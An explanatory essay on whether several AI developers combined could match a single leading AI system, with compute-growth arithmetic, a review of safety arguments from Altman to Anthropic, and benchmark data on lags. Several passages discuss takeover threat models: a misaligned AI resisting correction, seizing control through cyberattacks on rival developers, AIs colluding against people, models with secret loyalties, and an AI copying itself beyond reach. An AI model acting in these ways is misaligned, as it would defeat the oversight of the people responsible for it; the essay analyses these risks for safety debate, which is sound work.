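# Can a coalition of AI systems scale as fast as a single powerful one, and why it matters for safety

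## What would it mean for a coalition of AI systems to keep pace with a single one?

Several companies build general-purpose AI systems, and at any moment one of those systems is more capable than the others. Writers on AI risk often assume that if one system gets far ahead and becomes dangerous, the others together can match it. The danger could come from a *misaligned* system, which does not pursue what its overseers intend, or from a company or government that uses an obedient system to seize power. If the assumption holds, a single failure of either kind need not decide everyone's future, because others would be strong enough to resist.

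The assumption that a coalition of AI systems can keep pace with a single powerful one contains at least four claims. First, the other systems stay reasonably close behind the leading one. Second, their strength adds up even though they have separate owners. Third, they notice the threat and act on the same side in time. Fourth, the strength they can then use is enough to stop the leading system, which may require less or more strength than it has. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and doubt the second.

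The *leader* is the AI system or developer with the highest capability at a given time, and a *follower* is any system or developer behind it. A *coalition* is several separately owned or motivated AI systems, and the people behind them, acting together against a single rival. *Parity* is rough equality between the coalition and the leader, though the term means little unless we specify what is equal.

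### Systems, copies, developers and countries

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called parameters, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers can hold. A thousand copies of one model are not a coalition in the sense above, because they share one owner and one training history. If that training left a flaw in the model, every copy has it.

A developer has staff, money, chips and unreleased work as well as its best model, so a company whose public product trails the leader's may be closer than it looks, or further behind. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay on economic dominance after human-level AI, treats companies, countries and trading blocs separately, and its answer depends on which of these it compares. The United States alone produces about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies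 it produces more than half.

Size also trades off against control, so a bloc of countries may have far more resources than any company but direct them less well. Forethought points out that a country trying to keep its technology to itself would have to stop its own companies from selling it abroad, against their interest. A single company can more easily make only the trades that help it stay ahead.

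### What the coalition has to prevent

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an actor as having a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with a DSA might still be too cautious or too ethical to attempt this, or might try and fail, as Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

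Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it. A coalition of followers that could never defeat the leader might therefore still be able to make conquest ruinous, as nuclear-armed states already do to one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the view that a decisive advantage would require a swift lead in AI, large enough to undermine an adversary's nuclear deterrent, and gives reasons to doubt that anyone can build up such a lead.

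Nobody has measured how large a lead must be to be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could be enough if AI systems begin to improve AI very rapidly, since a few months might then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Kokotajlo estimated 0.3 to 3 years. He judged that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, then divided by 10 to 100 to account for a faster transition. The 30-year figure is a historical guess, and he has since called the model "a bit janky". In Forethought's scenario, a country gains a decisive lead without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the others until it produces more than 99% of world output.

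Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both give the lead as a length of time. How much a few months' lead matters depends on how much the leader gains in those months, and working that out requires a measure of what developers accumulate.

### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Running a finished model (*inference*) also takes compute, so a developer who uses chips to train the next model has fewer left to run copies of the current one.

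*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. The safety report cites an estimate of two- to sixfold a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade. The new analysis suggests that the gain could be as little as 20-fold at a small compute budget of 10^16 operations. At 2023 budgets, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, which underlies current language models. These results rest partly on extrapolation from small experiments to large budgets. If they are right, a new method can help a developer with more compute more, and a follower who copies the leader's method may not get the same gain. The difference should be modest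 between developers of similar size and very large between a frontier company and a university group.

*Effective compute* is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it. A developer with twice the chips and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that raw training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better training algorithms add a gain of about threefold. Together these give 13.5-fold growth a year, which the paper states more cautiously as "over 10x". Anthropic's informal estimate of another threefold gain from *post-training*, the refinement of a model after its main training run, would bring the total above 30-fold, but this is the least certain of the three factors. For examples, tenfold a year is a reasonable round number for recent growth, and a hundredfold a year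 can represent a period in which AI research has sped up considerably.

### How a lag becomes a ratio

A *lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how growing compute affects agreements to restrain AI, calls this the "calendar lag" and starts its follower six months behind. A *capability gap* is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower at one moment. People easily confuse the two, which leads to errors whenever the speed of progress changes.

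If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, it grows by a factor of G^(L/12) over L months. A follower L months behind has as much effective compute today as the leader had L months ago, so the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's is that same factor.

| Lag | Leader's multiple at G = 10 | at G = 30 | at G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
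| 4 months | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 12 months | 10 | 30 | 100 |

If a follower stays exactly four months behind while growth in effective compute speeds up from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, the leader goes from having 2.2 times the follower's effective compute to having 4.6 times. If the leader's multiple instead stays at 2.2 while growth speeds up in the same way, the lag falls from four months to two, and someone tracking only the lag in months will report that the follower is catching up.

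Kokotajlo made this mistake in 2019, when he argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a fairly gradual AI transition. He later withdrew a central step of that argument in a public review, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas that a project keeps to itself with a lead measured in clock time. He compares the situation to two identical cars accelerating up the same highway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows the whole way, but the second car is still three seconds behind at the top.

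Effective compute is an input, so a ratio of effective compute doesn't directly measure a gap in capability. If scores on some test rise by equal steps for every tenfold increase in effective compute, a four-month lag puts the follower a third of a step behind at G = 10 and two thirds of a step behind at G = 100. The gap in scores doubles and the compute ratio roughly doubles, even though the lag is still four months. On a different test, or a task that requires some minimum ability, the same ratio could make no difference or could determine whether the follower can do the task at all.

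*Agreements Have a Clock* also distinguishes lag from *catch-up time*, which is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. The two are equal only if the follower now progresses as fast as the leader did over the same stretch. A follower four months behind at G = 10 has to multiply its effective compute by 2.2. That takes four months if its effective compute grows tenfold a year, between six and seven months if it grows only fourfold, and two months if it can copy what the leader has already found and grow a hundredfold. Because lag describes the past, a coalition that means to respond to a threat needs to know its catch-up time.

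### Forty against sixty

Suppose a leader has 40 units of effective compute and three followers have 20 units each. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each follower is about 3.6 months behind the leader. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the lag is about 1.8 months. But together the followers have 60 units, 50% more than the leader.

Whether this counts as parity depends on whether one compares level of capability or share of resources. No follower matches the leader's *level*, so the leader wins any contest decided by who has the single most capable system. But the followers hold 60% of the total *resources*, which puts them ahead if they can combine. Forethought uses the same comparison in one of its examples, where a country with 25% of world output cannot outgrow the other 75% as long as the others trade with one another. Under the essay's assumptions, the leader would need more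 than half of the total to outgrow everyone else, and it has only 40 of the 100 units.

Keeping pace can also mean growing at the same *rate*. If everyone grows tenfold in a year, the leader has 400 units and each follower has 200. Each follower still has half as much as the leader, though the gap has grown from 20 units to 200. Forethought makes the same point with national economies: if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output stays eight times as large. Equal growth therefore preserves a coalition's majority, but a moderate difference in growth can remove it. If the leader grows fifteenfold while the followers grow tenfold, both sides have 600 units at the end of the year. Whether growth rates differ this way, and for how long, depends on feedback and copying rather than on the starting amounts.

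The coalition's majority also depends on every follower joining. If one follower stays out, the coalition has 40 units against the leader's 40. If that follower joins the leader instead, the two have 60 units against the coalition's 40.

All of this assumes that 20 + 20 + 20 makes 60. That is true for some purposes, such as scanning software for security flaws, where three companies can cover three times as much as one. AI research is a harder case. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises models that measure research in a single quantity, because they imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli thinks this implausible and splits the quantity in two. *Capability*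 is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a unit of compute yields on those tasks. (He also uses "effective compute" more narrowly than we do above, to mean the work that AI researchers can do on a given stock of chips.) More chips let more copies work on the tasks that AI can do, but people still have to do the rest.

In Tadepalli's model, this limits what extra copies can achieve. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output cannot exceed the output of the human researchers alone multiplied by (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how far work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. He sets σ to 0.61. With half the tasks automated, unlimited copies raise output to about 6 times that of the humans alone. The limit is about 10 times with 60% automated and about 62 times with 80%.

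If each of the four developers in this model has an equally large human staff, three followers whose systems can do half the tasks have a joint ceiling of about 18 times one developer's human output. A leader whose system can do 60% of the tasks has a lower ceiling than that, but at 80% its ceiling is far higher, and the followers could not reach it however many chips they added. The ceilings are equal when the leader's system can do about two thirds of the tasks. Tadepalli built the model to study a single research effort, not rival ones, and the leader would need plenty of compute to approach its ceiling. Still, the example gives a reason to expect that adding resources works fairly well while the capability gap is small and fails once it is wide.

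The followers also face practical obstacles to combining. Their chips sit in different buildings under different owners. Each follower has discoveries that the others lack and commercial reasons to keep them private, so three companies working in secret duplicate some of each other's work. They also have to agree that the leader is a threat, when each of them may be its customer or supplier. The coalition can lose a third of its 60 units to such causes before it drops to the leader's level. Whether real developers would lose less than that is an open question.

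## Which safety arguments depend on the coalition keeping pace?

People have used the idea that many AI systems can restrain a dangerous one to justify founding a company, giving models away, and designing AI in a particular way. These arguments differ a good deal in how closely the other systems must keep up with the most powerful one. Others think parity is the wrong goal and would rather a careful leader stayed well ahead.

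### Giving AI to everyone

When OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit, its founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and, in the wording now on OpenAI's website, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Two texts from 2015, Conn's *OpenAI Announced* and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, have "as is possible safely" instead, so the current version lacks the original's safety condition.

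The announcement doesn't explain why wide distribution would protect anyone. OpenAI's co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, did explain it to the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander quoted six days after the announcement in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would be much worse, because nothing could counteract it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

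1. Some people will use powerful AI to do harm, or will lose control of it.
2. If AI is freely available, most of the people who have it will mean well.
3. The systems of the well-meaning majority are together strong enough to stop the harmful ones. (*Needs parity.*)
4. So spreading AI widely is safer than leaving the best system with one company.

The third premise requires all the other systems combined to roughly match the dangerous one, so no single defender has to match it alone. It also assumes that a coalition with most of the resources will have a similar share of the influence, which is related to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Openness alone doesn't make the premise true, because publishing research gives others the methods but not the chips.

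Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, brought the chips into the argument. In an open letter of July 2024 he defended Meta's practice of releasing its Llama models for anyone to download, partly on the ground that "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors", a line that Columbia Journalism Review quotes. His version has different premises:

1. Open release gives attackers and defenders models of about the same generation. (*Needs parity.*)
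2. Governments and large institutions have much more compute than criminals do.
3. Between users of similar models, the one with more compute usually wins.
4. So open release lets large, law-abiding institutions keep small attackers in check.

This argument requires both sides to have equal models and the defenders to have far more compute. That reasonably describes a large bank facing a criminal gang, although Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, expects freely available models to leave cyber criminals "delighted". But the argument doesn't cover a bad actor who has the most compute. In the example where the leader has 40 units and three followers have 20 each, no larger actor exists to check the leader.

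The first premise also depends on leading developers choosing to release their best models openly. Most keep theirs private because open release lets rivals copy or adapt the core technology (Fortune, 2025). Meta had less commercial reason to do so, since by Zuckerberg's account its business didn't rely on selling access to models. But in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

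### Setting AI systems to watch one another

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, expects people to become too slow to police AI systems. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he complains that almost everyone pictures AI as a corporate slave, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine, and he thinks all three lead to disaster. In Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes instead that AI systems should gain by catching each other cheating, as lawyers, companies and scientists do.

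1. AI systems will become too fast and too clever for human regulators to supervise.
2. Other AI systems will still be able to follow what they do and notice misconduct.
3. Each system is a separate individual with an identity that others can verify, and it gains by exposing a rival.
4. These individuals are of "relatively equal competitive strength". (*Needs parity.*)
5. So they will hold each other to account, and can go on doing so as they all get smarter.

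Brin develops the third premise by proposing that every AI system above a certain level of ability keep a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of hardware. People and other AI systems could query the kernel to confirm whom they were dealing with, and would refuse to do business with a system that had none. Whistle-blowers would earn memory, processing power or physical resources.

He offers no comparable mechanism for keeping the systems equal. The rewards would work against equality, since a system that exposed many rivals would accumulate computing power. His scheme might still survive a moderate gap, because a weaker system can report a stronger one and many weak systems can refuse to trade with it. The scheme fails once the leader can hide its conduct from every watcher or no longer needs to trade.

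Brin admitted in 2023 that he didn't know whether his proposal would work. In a blog post of 31 January 2026, he expects AI systems to divide easily into separate units, but thinks they may struggle to stay separate enough to compete sincerely (Brin, 2026). He still kept the proposal, and in an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) he called for a unique digital licence for every AI agent and for "white hat" AI to fight predatory AI.

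The idea is older than Brin's essay. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, traces it to Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The institute's book *Gaming the Future* compares a world of varied AI systems to the American constitution, with its checks and balances. In a response to the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey objects that the constitution works because politicians have only a limited ability to collude, while AI systems may cooperate with each other much better than with people.

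McCluskey also notes that the two sides worry about different inequalities. Foresight is concerned with the usual differences in power within human societies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a balance among AI systems wouldn't save us, is thinking of something closer to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. McCluskey points out that a better balance of power among humans does little to help chimpanzees. Similarly, AI systems can be equal in power to one another while all being far more powerful than people.

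Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the general idea more simply, saying that good AI systems will stop the bad ones. His claim depends on the same parity as Altman's third premise, because the good systems must be strong enough, alone or together, to stop a bad one by the time it appears.

### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler questions whether there has to be a single powerful agent for other systems to balance. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited kind of task and together cover everything a general agent could do.

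1. Developers can get every useful capability, including the ability to improve AI, from systems with limited tasks and goals.
2. Such systems work as tools, and none of them has a reason to seek power.
3. People can have different systems propose and criticise answers, and one honest critic is enough to expose a misleading answer.
4. Nobody gains a large advantage by building a single agent with long-term goals instead. (*Needs parity.*)
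5. So people can have superhuman capabilities without having to set one superhuman agent against another.

Here, the services together must keep pace with the best unified agent. If an agent were much more capable than a well-organised set of services running on the same compute, whoever built it would take the lead, and the others would face the problem Drexler wanted to avoid. The third premise adds a smaller requirement, that a critic not be far weaker than the system it checks, because a much weaker critic may not recognise a bad answer.

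McCluskey finds this more promising than Foresight's approach, but thinks it would be reckless to treat it as the default outcome. He doesn't expect typical software developers to pay for Drexler's safeguards unless worry about AI collusion becomes widespread. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of buying enough time for people to find something more stable with superintelligent advice, though this is one blogger's guess. Companies have since begun selling general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so customers evidently find unified agents useful. This counts somewhat against the fourth premise, though it doesn't show how large the agents' advantage is.

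### Keeping careful developers ahead

Alexander's 2015 essay, a reply to OpenAI, centers on a race between two imaginary researchers, Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

1. Building an AI without testing it is faster than building one and making sure it is safe.
2. If careful researchers publish their discoveries, careless ones can use them at once, and the most careless person in the world sets the pace.
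3. Progress may be so fast beyond a certain point that nobody can respond to the first system that gets there. (*Denies parity.*)
4. A powerful AI with the wrong goals may resist correction.
5. So open release risks human extinction in order to prevent something less bad, which is one company having too much power.

To illustrate the third premise, Alexander imagines an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He accepts that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if AI passes through the human level slowly, because there would then be many roughly equal systems. But he doubts that the plan is necessary even then. A government would probably act once it noticed a company becoming a quarter as powerful as itself, so the company could win only by growing too fast for the government to respond. If AI allows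 growth that fast, distributing it doesn't help. This is a good argument against OpenAI's plan as long as the government is alert and honest, but it doesn't cover the case where the government itself misuses AI.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, accepted much of this in an email that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that if progress is sudden and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware. He concluded that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine "to not share the science". OpenAI likewise promised on an early mission page to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely, which is different from spreading the AI itself. That promise doesn't require parity, but everyone else has to trust the leader to keep it.

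Sutskever's mention of hardware points to a weakness in Alexander's essay. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, also answered Alexander by asking how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. If it requires a very large amount, Alexander's Dr. Amoral can't just download the plans and run the AI.

Alexander has since changed his mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from 2026, he explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan before they knew about compute and scaling. They had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a copy could become a frontier developer. He is now neutral about *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More than a hundred companies, including Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed a letter supporting such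 models that year.

Alexander estimates that the best private models are about six months ahead of the best open ones and expects the gap to last. If the private models are aligned, their developers have six months to warn others and prepare before an open model becomes equally dangerous. So he still wants careful developers to lead, but no longer thinks that openness lets careless ones overtake them. The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI progresses.

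Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries:

1. The governments that host the most capable developers will shape the rules for AI and gain military advantages from it.
2. An authoritarian government with the best AI could automate repression that now depends on human enforcers.
3. When rivals are neck and neck, developers feel pressure to skip safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate.
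4. So democracies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. (*Rejects parity.*)

Anthropic estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It expects an advantage in compute to lead to an advantage in algorithms, because researchers need compute to run experiments. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's output of computing power is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. To lengthen the lead, it recommends tighter controls on chips and action against Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones.

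The third premise, that a close race makes developers less careful, bears most directly on parity, and the evidence for it is thin. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. That is a reason to doubt that those developers are careful, but it doesn't show that a close race made them less so. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its competitors.

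A lead of 12 to 24 months falls within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive. At tenfold annual growth, it would give American developers 10 to 100 times the effective compute of their Chinese rivals. Anthropic is therefore asking for the kind of lead that Altman and Brin wanted to prevent, arguing that democracies should have it. If a government or developer on the leading side became dangerous, most of the checks would have to come from elections, courts and rival developers within that bloc.

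### One Western project or several

Some proposals would remove the rival developers too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged all their work on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) into a single project. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooled compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to slow down at a critical moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the trained model, or blockading Taiwan. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would be a more tempting target.

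Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing projects have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, and the expertise to discover whether a rival has built a secret loyalty into its model, so that the model covertly serves one person or group. They also have to sell their best products to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access to strong AI. A single project could adopt checks and balances as policy, but it could also abandon them later. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

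These benefits require some parity among the projects. A rival that is years behind puts little pressure on the leader's sales and may not understand the leader's systems well enough to expose anything. Forethought doesn't say how close the projects must be. Its note also points to a trade-off for a coalition. If three followers with 20 units each merged, they would have 60 units and avoid the losses that separate ownership causes. But the merged project would be the new leader, and the old leader, with 40 units, would be the only large check on it.

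### One dominant AI, a few, or very many

In a speculative essay from January 2026, AI researcher Beren Millidge describes the range of possible outcomes. At one end, a single AI controls everything. In the middle, a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. At the other end, there are so many AIs that economics and evolution describe them better than game theory does.

If one AI will control everything, its developers have to align it the first time. With several AI systems, people can learn from a failure and do better with the next system. One misaligned system also needn't be catastrophic, provided that enough of the others are aligned and attackers don't have a great advantage. However, competition may favour systems that devote no resources to helping people, so systems that start out aligned may lose out or change.

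Millidge argues that for one AI to take control, it would have to double its capability in much less time than its closest rivals need to catch up. If training a successor takes three to six months, as he thinks is common now, a leader that is only a few months ahead won't get through many rounds of improvement. The leader would also have to turn its greater intelligence into control before the others caught up. He thinks a cyberattack on rival developers is the most obvious way, since winning elections or cornering markets would probably take too long.

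A leader might also pull ahead gradually, because more resources usually bring faster growth. Millidge responds by comparing this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, where a player facing computer opponents tends to snowball until nobody can stop him, but human opponents see this coming and combine against him. Millidge expects AI systems to do the same, so a leader could beat any one rival and still lose to several at once.

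This is the clearest statement of the coalition argument, but games are weak evidence for it. Millidge concedes that players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning, whereas real states have communicated poorly and wanted other things as well. AI companies are closer to states in having other goals, since a follower may also be the leader's customer.

Millidge also disagrees with Anthropic about the effects of a close race. He thinks that if a single dominant AI would probably be bad, even a developer that can't win should race, because a smaller gap gives the winner less time to take control. Anthropic worries that the same pressure could harm safety work. Both effects could be real, and neither source estimates which is larger. Millidge leans towards a future with several AI systems, but he calls confident predictions "foolhardy".

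### How much parity each argument needs

Brin's proposal is the most demanding, since every system has to be roughly level with every other. Zuckerberg's argument also requires the models to be level, but not their compute. The arguments of Altman, LeCun and Millidge require only that the followers combined be level with the leader, and Drexler's requires that his services combined match a unified agent. Forethought's case for several projects is less demanding, because a rival can expose misconduct or offer customers an alternative even if it is somewhat behind. Deterrence requires the least, since the followers only have to ensure that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good.

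The example of a leader with 40 units and three followers with 20 each separates these arguments:

| Argument | Does it hold with 40 against 20 + 20 + 20? |
|---|---|
| Brin: equals police each other | Doubtful, since the leader has twice as much as any rival |
| Zuckerberg: large actors check small ones | Yes against small attackers, no against the leader |
| Altman, LeCun, Millidge: the others combine | Yes, if they act together and lose less than a third of their strength |
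| Drexler: services match any agent | Only if the followers' services work together about as well as one agent |
| Forethought: rivals scrutinise each other | Probably, if each follower can still understand the leader's systems |
| Deterrence: an attack costs too much | Possibly with a single follower, if it can do enough damage |
| Anthropic: the right side has a long lead | No, since at tenfold growth the lead is under four months |

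Deterrence can work despite the largest gap, but only on a leader that has something to lose and believes the followers would retaliate. A government or company that wants to survive usually fits that description. A misaligned AI might not, particularly if it had copied itself to places the followers couldn't reach.

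## How far behind the leader are other AI developers?

In June 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level on a broad index of ability. Google's best model was about five months behind them, and the best model that anyone could download was about seven months behind. Other methods give shorter or longer lags for some of the same models, and all of them leave out models that developers have not released.

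### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

A single test of AI soon stops being useful, because once every leading model scores close to 100%, it can't show which of them is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many tests, or *benchmarks*, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In effect, it gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope k, and looks for the values that best fit all the results together. A model's expected score on a benchmark then follows a logistic curve:

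expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability from there. Models released years apart may have few benchmarks in common, but each shares some with models released in between, which puts them all on one scale.

Epoch chose the index's scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain roughly meant that a model could complete tasks twice as long in tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. If that still holds, a model eight points behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can.

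The curve also shows how an easy test makes the gap between two models look smaller. Suppose the models are eight points apart in ability and a benchmark has a slope of 0.2. If the benchmark's difficulty lies midway between them, they score 31% and 69%. If its difficulty is 15 points below the weaker model's ability, they score 95% and 99%. Someone who saw only the second pair of scores would think the weaker model had nearly caught up.

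Epoch reduces this problem by giving more weight to benchmarks that still separate the models, which works as long as enough hard benchmarks exist. At the top of the scale, the uncertainty is large and extends further above the estimates than below them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has an estimated score of 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3. Its lead could be much larger than estimated, although other recent models have similarly lopsided intervals.

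Developers can also train their models specifically to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leader than they are.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after that, up to June 2026, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

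The seven-week figure is for individual models, and developers hold the lead for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 replaced it, and the company kept the lead for more than six months. It led again from April to November 2025 with four models in a row (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro). Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. In many of the 17 changes, therefore, one OpenAI model replaced another, which isn't evidence that rivals keep up.

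Epoch also counts any increase in the top estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. In its data from late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 156.6 and leads for two weeks from 19 February. After Epoch added more results, the model's score fell to 155.1, below the scores of two models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released on 5 February, so Google no longer counts as the leader for those two weeks.

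The scores from June 2026 give a picture of the wider field:

| Developer | Best scored model | Score | Points behind | Frontier had passed this score by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | December 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | November 2025 |
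| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | November 2025 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | August 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | August 2025 |

Anthropic, in second place, was level with the leader to within the margin of error, but the third-placed developer was six points behind. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points represent about five months of progress. If stopping the leader had required at least one other developer at the same level, only Anthropic would have qualified.

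A snapshot like this makes developers that haven't released a model recently look further behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only two weeks behind the frontier when it came out in February. The order also keeps changing. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported results from its own test of realistic office work, which uses private questions. Two Anthropic models came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and then Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

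### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found an average lag of three months.

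The four-month estimate depends heavily on the words "not significantly better". Epoch recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and treats the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can pass as equal. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag rises to six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore a low estimate, even before allowing for training aimed at benchmarks.

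Most of the best open-weight models come from China, but not all Chinese models are open. Alibaba keeps the parameters of Qwen3.7-Max private, and in June 2026 that model scored slightly higher than any open one. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The American government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found an earlier set of DeepSeek models behind the best American ones. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the American leaders. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch's scores are consistent with that estimate, since V4 Pro scores very slightly lower than GPT-5, which came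 out eight and a half months earlier.

### Hacking tasks

General indexes may miss the abilities that would matter most in a conflict between AI systems. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025.

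The lower figure comes from 70 short security tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these longer tests as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow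 a long plan, and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

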